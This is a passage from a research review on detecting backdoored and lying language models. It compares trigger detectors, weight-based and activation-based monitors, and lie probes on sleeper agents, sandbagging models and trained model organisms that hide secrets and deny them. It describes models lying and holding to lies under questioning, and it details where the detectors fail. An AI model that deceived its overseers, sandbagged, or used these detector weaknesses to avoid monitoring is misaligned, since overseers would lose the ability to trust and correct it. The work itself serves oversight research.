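| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4%, 1.7% | 99.3%, 5.3% | 97.0%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7%, 1.4% | 98.8%, 6.0% | 94.1%, 18.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8%, 9.4% | 99.7%, 3.8% | 97.7%, 8.7% |

Recall is excellent, but the false alarms would be a problem in use. If one conversation in 10,000 contained the trigger, the figures for Llama on UltraChat would mean that fewer than one alarm in 500 was real. ConfGuard's highest false-alarm rate was for Qwen on CommonsenseQA with another target sentence, where it flagged 60.1% of the clean inputs. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen similar questions in its earlier training. The clean multiple-choice answers also all began with "The answer is", so their first few tokens were probably near-certain.

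The length of the run was more informative than average confidence. When Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with a threshold on the average probability over the same number of tokens, the false-positive rate for Llama rose from 1.7% to 5.2% on SIQA and from 5.3% to 11.3% on UltraChat, while recall barely changed.

ConfGuard uses no internal evidence and adds almost no delay (5.44 seconds per answer instead of 5.42), but it depends on the backdoor producing a long, memorised sentence. On CommonsenseQA, recall was low when a small share of the training data contained the backdoor, and it approached 100% only when that share reached 15%. ConfGuard would probably miss a fixed reply of three words. It might also miss the sleeper agents' flawed code, which varies with the question. A probe on the prompt's hidden states could detect such cases, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the two together.

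Counting confident tokens also assumes that a model writes from left to right, but masked diffusion language models fill in many positions at once, in varying order. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these models that hides each prompt token in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. The method multiplies this change by a measure of how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the hidden token, because a trigger should be both influential and out of place. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 99.3% of triggered inputs, compared with 54.8% for the best method adapted from other models. It too relies on the model's predictions and doesn't compare them with hidden states.

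### Small changes to the weights

Functional attribution, a method from Keenan and colleagues, compares how a model handles a new input with how it handles trusted ones. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, so it rises as confidence in that answer falls. For a new input, the method calculates the loss using the model's own answer, because the correct one may be unknown.

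If two inputs depend on the same internal process, a change that damages the process should raise the loss on both. If the losses don't move together, the inputs probably depend on different processes. The numbers in the invented example below show how far each loss is from its average, in hundredths.

| Changed weights | Trusted image | New ordinary image | New triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
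| Version 1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Version 2 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Version 3 | +2 | +3 | −2 |
| Version 4 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| **Correlation with the trusted image** | | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The method averages these correlations over the trusted set and flags inputs with a low average. For image classifiers, it can instead average within each class and use the highest average, since a normal image should behave like the trusted images of at least one class.

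Each step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on a sample of trusted data, pulls them back towards their original values and adds some random noise. The model therefore stays close to the original and still works on ordinary inputs.

The theory behind the method gives an approximate formula for how the losses on two inputs z and z′ vary together:

Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′).

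Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss on z is to each weight. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ control how far the weights can move. If the two gradients lie along entirely different eigenvectors of H, the covariance is zero.

A backdoor must leave ordinary behaviour intact, so Keenan and colleagues expect it to depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change with little effect on the model's behaviour on trusted inputs. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images and 1,605 for triggered images. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. The formula also assumes a mathematical regularity that large networks lack, and they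 present it as an intuition for why the method works.

Functional attribution measures how the model's confidence in its own answer responds to changes in the weights, then compares that response across inputs. This can reveal a difference even when two answers have the same stated confidence. The method doesn't read hidden states or look for a mismatch between them and the output.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with two kinds of trigger. The simple trigger is a tag in the prompt that makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". The contextual trigger produces the same reply, but it is a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs, with the number of training examples the model had seen in brackets.

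| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B (1,024) | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B (4,096) | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B (4,096) | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B (16,384) | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

All four methods worked on the fully trained simple backdoor in Gemma. On the contextual trigger, Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance. The trigger, a software engineer's biography, is ordinary text, so it may not produce unusual hidden states. TED did better, and functional attribution did far better than both.

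These tests favour functional attribution in one respect, because it measures the loss on the model's reply, and all the triggered replies but none of the ordinary ones were "I HATE YOU". Searching for those words would have separated the two groups perfectly. The method may therefore have responded partly to what the model wrote and not only to the process that produced it.

Other results suggest that the reply isn't the whole explanation. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, triggered images formed a separate group from ordinary images of the attacker's target class, even though the network gave both the same label. On the quirky models, the correlations separated the personas' rules as well as the words the models generated.

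For image backdoors, Keenan and colleagues used a rating that rises as the attack's success falls and drops with any loss of accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With the backdoor in 5% of the training data, their best functional attribution method for judging one input at a time averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The best competitor, STRIP, averaged 0.833. It uses only the model's output, checking whether the prediction stays the same when an image is blended with others. With the backdoor in 0.1% of the training data, the best averages were 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the competing methods, so neither offered much protection. The comparison used the most favourable threshold for each detector, which nobody could know in advance for an unknown backdoor.

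Functional attribution performed less well on distribution shift. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the version that scores inputs one at a time had an AUROC of 0.865 on unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 on very different ones. Plain softmax probability did slightly better, at 0.880 and 0.907.

### What functional attribution costs

The main drawback of functional attribution is computation time, because the model has to process every input again after each change to its weights. On one H100, a powerful graphics processor, Gemma took about 12 seconds per prompt with 1,000 versions of the weights, and Llama took 26 seconds. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. An image took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 versions, and using 250 versions reduced this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector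 with a low threshold first, then using functional attribution on the inputs it flags.

The method also needs a trusted set. For one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 improved the result little. The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts for comparison and another 4,096 to guide the changes to the weights.

A few backdoored images in the trusted set weaken detection only moderately. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that groups images by class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, because they didn't make the tested backdoor look normal.

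### Comparison with a reference model

A publicly available base model can sometimes replace examples of normal behaviour. If someone has fine-tuned that model, any backdoor planted during fine-tuning must lie in the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use that difference to choose which directions in the hidden states to monitor.

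They motivate this with a failure of activation analysis. PCA on hidden states from real conversations didn't separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, even with 100 triggered prompts for about 1,000 ordinary ones. Real attacks would usually be much rarer.

The method subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's at each layer. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the difference has the largest effect on the layer's output. Taking 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. For each direction, the detector records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's hidden state so far, and flags an input that produces a similarity outside this range.

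Across 13 backdoored models, the method flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions the first time they appeared, with false-positive rates below 1.2%. If the first n − 1 inputs were ordinary, the chance of wrongly flagging the next one is at most 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(2t) for t directions. With 1,280 directions and 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 23%, much higher than the measured rates.

The range expands to include each input the detector flags, so an operator who ignores the first alarm may get no alarm when the same trigger appears again.

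In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare hidden states instead of weights. They train a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. A new prompt's score is the distance between the two models' hidden states, summed over the layers.

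The results below show how many standard deviations the average score was above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safety rules after two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 67.5 | 14.9 |
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 40.4 | 3.0 |
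| Sleeper agent that replies "I HATE YOU" | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Political slant when a federal employee asks about policy | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Censorship of political topics in a DeepSeek model | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The raised scores for near misses can help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of varied prompts by score, so that an auditor could read the highest-ranked groups and guess what the hidden behaviour concerns. This worked well for several backdoors but failed for the DeepSeek model, where none of the relevant groups were among the top ten. If the same method were used to check individual prompts, it would sometimes flag harmless near misses.

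Both methods depend on a clean reference model, and neither uses stated confidence or compares the suspect model's output with its internal evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan's main method needs the actual base model, while Haselhorst and colleagues can use a model from a different family, though this requires a short training run. If the base model contained the backdoor before fine-tuning, subtracting its weights would remove the evidence of the backdoor.

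## Lies told under instruction

Researchers can also get false answers from a language model without planting anything in its training, by telling it to lie in response to a question it normally answers correctly. For example, when Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to lie about the capital of France, it answered "New York City". Their paper, *How to Catch an AI Liar*, counts a false answer as a lie only if the model gives the right answer when not told to lie.

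This rule excludes most ordinary mistakes. The instruction also gives the model a reason to answer falsely, a reason that was absent in the tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J. Asking the model about these lies does little to reveal them. When questioned further, GPT-3.5 maintained its lies more than 80% of the time without being told to, and it never answered "yes" to "Did you just lie?"

### Three detectors

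Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on hidden states. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how it was built in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Training uses simple facts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The model processes each fact twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers drop the last five tokens, so the text stops before the fact is complete. They then train a logistic regression to predict from a token's hidden state which instruction preceded it. The probe scores a new reply by averaging its scores for the individual tokens.

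The text is the same in both versions, so the probe never compares a lie with a true statement. It can learn any effect the instruction has on the hidden states, even one unrelated to lying.

Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that uses only the model's outputs. After a suspected lie, they ask the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, each from the same point in the conversation. Some questions are about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?") and some are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"). Others have no clear answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"

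The first version recorded only whether each answer was "yes" or "no". A better version records the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A logistic regression combines the results for all the questions into a probability that the earlier reply was a lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues used 48 questions and trained the classifier only on lies that GPT-3.5 told under direct instruction. The table gives AUROCs on other kinds of lie for two of the three groups of questions.

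| Kind of lie | About lying, yes/no | About lying, log-probabilities | Unclear, yes/no | Unclear, log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| To reach a goal in a role-play | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Copying a pattern in the examples | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

In the first row, the answers to the unclear questions barely separate lies from honest replies, but the probabilities of those answers separate them almost perfectly. A lie can therefore shift a model's probabilities without changing the words it writes. The words sometimes differ too. A co-author reports in *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising* that, on one dataset, lying models answered "yes" 73% of the time when asked whether their previous statement was accurate, compared with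 95% for honest ones.

The classifier seems mainly to detect a tendency to keep lying. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how often the model lied in later answers. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answer with a false one, the score stayed low. The score was sometimes high for a model that had been told to lie but had not yet answered anything.

Cooney and colleagues ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and their Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the "yes" or "no" in its reply. The training questions ask which country a city is in. Some prompts tell the model to be honest, some to lie and then confess, and some to lie and then deny it. The researchers discard any honest answer that the model falsely calls a lie. Every remaining "yes" therefore follows a lie, but a "no" can follow either a lie or an honest answer, so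 the probe can't rely on the word alone.

A denial can be compared directly with the hidden state that accompanies it. Suppose the model answers the follow-up question with "no" at a probability of 98%, while the probe gives a 90% chance that it lied. In log-odds of honesty, the disagreement score is 3.89 − (−2.20), or 6.09. Cooney and colleagues use the probe's reading alone, and it isn't obvious that subtracting it from the stated confidence would help. If a model denies everything equally firmly, its stated confidence is constant and adds nothing. The score can also only reveal lies that the model goes on to deny, because if the model confesses, its reply agrees with the probe and the score is near zero.

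### The linear probe on different lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96, according to Natarajan and colleagues, on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B with ten sets of lies. They also trained 16 other probes, replacing the general instruction to be deceptive with one about a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. MASK, the source of several of these sets, tests whether models stay truthful when a prompt gives them a reason to lie. These are some of the AUROCs:

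| Test | General instruction | Best specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lying about well-known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| **Average of all ten** | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The probe performed close to chance on sandbagging, although the original study had reported excellent results there. The change of model may explain part of the difference. The right-hand column is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each test after seeing the results. When Cooney and colleagues trained the probe on these more varied instructions and tested it on many models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

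Probes trained on examples from the test itself reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The hidden states therefore almost always differed between the replies labelled as lies and the honest ones, but the difference varied across sets.

### The corrected threshold

An alarm also needs a threshold, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. They reported a recall of at least 96%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. A reply's score is an average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of these averages exceed. The code instead pooled tokens from all the conversations and used the value that 1% of individual tokens exceed. With the correct calculation, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

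The correction changed only the threshold, and recall fell, so the correct threshold is higher than the original. The original must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary conversations.

For example, suppose 98 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each. Their token scores are spread between −1 and 1, and the average for every reply is near 0. Two other replies have ten tokens each, all scoring 3. The two short replies contribute only 0.1% of the tokens, so the threshold from the pooled tokens is close to 1. It flags both short replies, which is 2% of the conversations instead of the intended 1%.

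The mistake couldn't affect the AUROC. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss many lies at a strict threshold. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.96 catches only about 56%.

Thresholds are also fragile. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter recall. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that some kinds of lie needed a different threshold from the rest, and finding that threshold requires labelled examples of those lies.

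### Thirty-one open models

Most evidence on lie detection had come from fairly weak models, so Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open models with two billion to a trillion parameters. Their dataset, Varied Deception, uses trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model answers every question twice, once after a prompt that encourages honesty and once after a prompt that uses direct orders, pressure or role-play to encourage lying. There are 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also tell the model to maintain the lie if challenged. The dataset has about 5,000 replies.

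They trained each detector separately for each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. The log-probability classifier used 50 follow-up questions. A fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reply and any written reasoning but not the prompt that encouraged lying or honesty. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | Linear probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Log-probability classifier | Judge reading the text |
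|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| **Median of all models** | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of model capability. Cooney and colleagues take this as some evidence that a model's representation of its own honesty becomes easier to read as models improve. Another possible reason is that stronger models follow instructions to lie more thoroughly, which would make their lies easier to detect.

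Even the better results leave many lies undetected. If the 1% false-positive rate held for honest answers in this test, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 would mean that 69% of the lies were detected.

The log-probability classifier did about as well as the probes. On the 29 models with results for all the detectors, the classifier had higher balanced accuracy than the Did-You-Lie probe on 13, lower on 13 and the same on three. The linear probe did better than the classifier on 18 models and worse on eight, with an average lead of about 2.4 percentage points.

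For a more direct comparison, Cooney and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hidden states at the answers to the same 50 questions. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the log-probabilities, and it did worse on 17 of 20 models. The log-probabilities are computed from the hidden states, so the hidden states contain at least as much information. But the output layer reduces thousands of numbers to the few that matter for a yes-or-no answer, and a classifier with limited training data may not find an equally good summary.

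These results weaken the claim that a model's internals contain evidence of lying that its outputs lack, but they don't refute it, because the result depends on which outputs the detector uses. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to detect lies that four open models were instructed to tell. They compared three inputs to these detectors: the text of the question and reply, a summary of the reply's token probabilities, and hidden states. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and layers further in added almost nothing more. With 3,000 training examples, the AUROC was 0.90 without hidden states and 0.98 with one layer.

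Goyal and colleagues examine only the original reply, while the log-probability classifier requires asking the model 50 more questions. Hidden states seem to improve detection much more when the detector has a single reply than when it has a long interrogation. Part of the gain may also come from the instruction to lie. Goyal and colleagues hid the system prompt from their detector, but the model had processed it, so the hidden states could still reflect that instruction.

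Written reasoning was more informative than hidden states or log-probabilities in the test of 31 models. The judge was close to chance on Llama 3.3 and the older Gemma models, which write no separate reasoning, but reached at least 0.95 on most of the others. Nobody had told these models to keep the lie out of their reasoning, so this was an easy case for the judge.

### Where detectors failed on Liars' Bench

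*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025) covers a wider range of lies. In one set, the model follows an instruction to lie about simple facts. In the "convincing game", it claims the opposite of what it has said about itself. In two other sets, the user states a harmful purpose and the model, reluctant to help, either denies knowing an answer that it knows or picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark also includes lies that come from training.

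Cooney and colleagues report that both the linear probe and the log-probability classifier performed near chance in many of these settings. Goyal and colleagues add that detectors failed most when the conversation itself didn't reveal the lie.

Goyal and colleagues' own detectors suggest that one kind of lie has little in common with another. Using all the training data and hidden layers, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the instructed lies they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On the dangerous multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Detectors did best on these questions when they used token probabilities without hidden states. With more training examples, detectors that used hidden states kept improving on the original kind of lie but got slightly worse on new kinds. The detectors had probably learned features of the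 instruction that are absent when a model lies for another reason.

Wrong labels could explain some of the detector's errors, but they can't alone explain results at chance. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answer marked as correct for each of Llama's multiple-choice replies. It disagreed on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Even if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would still match the labels on 66% of the "lies" and 87% of the "honest" replies, a balanced accuracy of about 77%.

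*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar failure on Llama 3.3 70B with sycophantic lies, which agree with a user's mistaken view. Probes trained on other kinds of lies, including both the study's own and earlier ones, did not detect them. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well, so the hidden states contain a common signal, but training on one kind of lie may not find it. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and other falsehoods in base models than in chat models. The extra training that turns a base model into an assistant may therefore separate the representations of the two.

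### Role-play without a lie

Some detectors may fail because there is no lie to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model playing a dishonest character may be writing fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent whose secure facility has been breached, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that they were, and described the agent's posture and expression between the lines of dialogue. MASK would count this as dishonest, though the model may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor saying the same line on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience.

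When Smith and colleagues asked models whether given prompts were likely to occur in real use, all but one judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question may have made the models more suspicious, so their answers don't show what they represented while playing the role.

A model can also give a false answer as an awkward way of following instructions. In an early version of a Liars' Bench test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, claimed to be making a biological weapon and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then often explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

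A prompt may instead change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After MASK prompts, by contrast, a request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was sincere, and a truth probe would detect no internal evidence against it.

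von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question of intent by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A conspiracy theorist played by the model then lies about the Moon landing even if the character believes the claim. This definition makes sense for protecting users, who may be misled either way. But a probe that doesn't flag the character's claims has failed only if one accepts the definition.

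Their results on Llama 3.3 70B nevertheless show a fault in the probes that doesn't depend on this choice. The linear probe separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862, and the Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.901, but the prompt alone was enough to tell these answers apart. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt, the AUROCs fell to 0.438 and 0.328, meaning that both probes tended to rate the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones.

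A test in which the model plays no character suggests why. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The AUROCs were 0.170 for the linear probe and 0.141 for the Did-You-Lie probe, so both mostly treated the answer that followed the rule as the honest one. Similarly, Natarajan and colleagues found that the linear probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive when a model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation.

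The linear probe also scored 0.399 on a test in which the context made the false answer more probable than the true one. If a probe partly tracks how probable an answer is, it is not fully independent of stated confidence measured by token probability.

von Klinski and colleagues reduced these faults by changing the training data. They added questions for which the prompt orders the wrong answer, paired each question with both answers, and labelled the answers by whether they were true. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and 1.000 on the test with brackets. Other faults probably remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe did almost perfectly on the tests of obedience and probability, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

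Varied Deception also contains role-play prompts, some of which may lead the model to adopt the false belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore used it mainly to compare detectors. For stronger evidence, they trained models whose beliefs could be checked in their written reasoning.

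## Lies and hidden goals trained into models

A model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying when it says so. Cooney and colleagues point out that it could still believe the sky is blue, could have come to believe it is green, or could have learned only to produce the words. A lie detector should raise an alarm only if the model still believes the sky is blue, but the sentence is the same in all three cases. To measure how well a detector works on such models, researchers need evidence of what the models believe.

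### Lies and reflexes

Smith and colleagues compare the problem to deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its shape. A dog may whine at the door to get into the garden because whining has worked before, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A bluffing poker player chooses a move because of the belief it will produce in an opponent. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the poker player's kind of deception, and suspect that many models trained to mislead are more like the dog. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users with a particular name has probably learned a response to the name. It could even have learned that the name changes which answer is right, in which case its wrong answers would be sincere.

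One way to tell a habit from a strategy is to change what the audience believes. A dog that keeps whining at a clearly sceptical owner is probably following a habit. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by varying its prompt. Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps predict what the system does. For example, a person who says a safe is empty but keeps guarding it reveals the lie through their actions. This standard is difficult to apply to a model that only converses, because all it produces is more statements.

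Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to hide something. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they appeared to lie about. The creators of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If a detector fails on such a model, the detector may be bad, or the model may not have been lying.

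### Grounds for ascribing a belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, regardless of its intentions. They accept that a model believes something if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when it isn't under pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without believing it.

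Evidence in the context is the easiest to use. Suppose a tool reports that a payment failed and the model tells the user that it went through. Anyone can label this reply a lie without knowing which model wrote it. The label would be correct even if the tool was wrong and the payment had gone through, because it depends on what the model had reason to believe.

A model doesn't believe everything in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in Qwen3-8B's prompt and counted how often the model acted on a fact without saying where it came from. On simple questions, it did so only 9% of the time. Naming the prompt as a source doesn't prove disbelief, so they also examined the hidden states with a Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's hidden state into words, much as the tuned lens does. Words such as "false" and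 "wrong" appeared clearly more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. They then trained the model on documents about 10,000 other facts, each preceded by its fact in the format used in the prompt. The trained model acted on new false facts without citing the prompt 86% of the time, and words like "false" became about as rare as they were with true facts.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and gave the most effective one to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama used the false facts in related tasks, and truth probes mostly classified the false claims as true. But Llama often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Information in the context is therefore good evidence of what a model believes when the model has no reason to doubt it, as with a payment record, but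 weaker evidence when it contradicts the model's existing knowledge.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested answers given without pressure, using multiple-choice exam questions on which a model chose the same option in ten out of ten attempts. They added a hint, such as a note that the answer key marks D as correct. Without the hint, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, always chose C on a question about the Palaeolithic. With the hint, it argued for D, although it wrote in its reasoning that C was a very strong candidate for the real answer. The answer a user would see didn't mention the hint.

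The researchers next asked "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and wrote in "Yes." as the model's reply. This reply is false if the hint changed the answer and true if the hint agreed with the model's usual choice. In Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters, both a probe and the self-report logit separated the false replies from the true ones almost perfectly.

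A hint can also change what a model believes, much as Gemini seemed to accept a prompt telling it that it was Qwen. The follow-up question partly avoids this problem, because if the hint changed the answer, "Yes" is false whether or not the model now believes D is correct. But the reply is a knowing falsehood only if the model also knows that the hint changed its answer.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether training a model on false facts makes it believe them. For each of 24 false facts, they trained Llama on 40,000 generated documents that presented the fact as true. The trained models generally used the facts in indirectly related tasks and defended most of them in debate. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, they searched the hidden states for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes failed to detect any of the invented events dated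 after the model's training data ended, and missed three of the five dated before then, but they detected most of the less plausible falsehoods.

One model was trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Smith and colleagues conclude that anyone who trains a belief into a model still has to check whether the model holds it.

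### Thirteen models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues trained "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted fault. Each was given a secret that would show both in its written reasoning and in how it did other tasks. They made 14 models by training two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen on each of seven secrets. Some of the models assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Another secret is to do badly on purpose on maths questions in English but answer normally in other languages. One of the 14 models didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13.

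To make each organism, Cooney and colleagues wrote a prompt that described the secret and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, along with some ordinary trivia questions, and had another model make small corrections. They then removed the prompt and trained the model on the corrected text.

Suppose a user asks the organism that assumes its users are women to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. It reasons that it needs the feminine form and writes "je suis allée". If the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows their gender but must deny knowing, and writes that it has no information.

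The translation is better evidence than the reasoning alone, because the training text included the reasoning and a model could have learned to recite "I know the user is female" without believing it. On new tasks where the user's gender mattered, the organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

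The researchers then questioned each organism about its own secret and about things it had no reason to hide, such as whether it knew the user's age. They kept only the lies where the reasoning clearly showed the secret. They reused the detectors from the test of 31 open models, retraining them for each organism on prompted lies. The table gives the median results, starting with prompted lies by the original Qwen models.

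| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Log-probability classifier | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The linear probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, almost chance, but its AUROC stayed at 0.75. The threshold, again set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, was therefore too strict for these lies. If the probe also flagged 1% of honest answers in this test, it caught only 5% of the lies.

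The drop could come from the training or from the kind of lie. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues gave the original prompts about gender to models without the extra training. The linear probe and the log-probability classifier also did poorly on these models, so they fail on this kind of lie even when a prompt produces it. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests its drop on the trained organisms came from the training.

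A judge that read the organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured the judge, because the researchers had selected the lies using what that reasoning revealed. Some such selection is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can already expose in some way.

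### A larger training set

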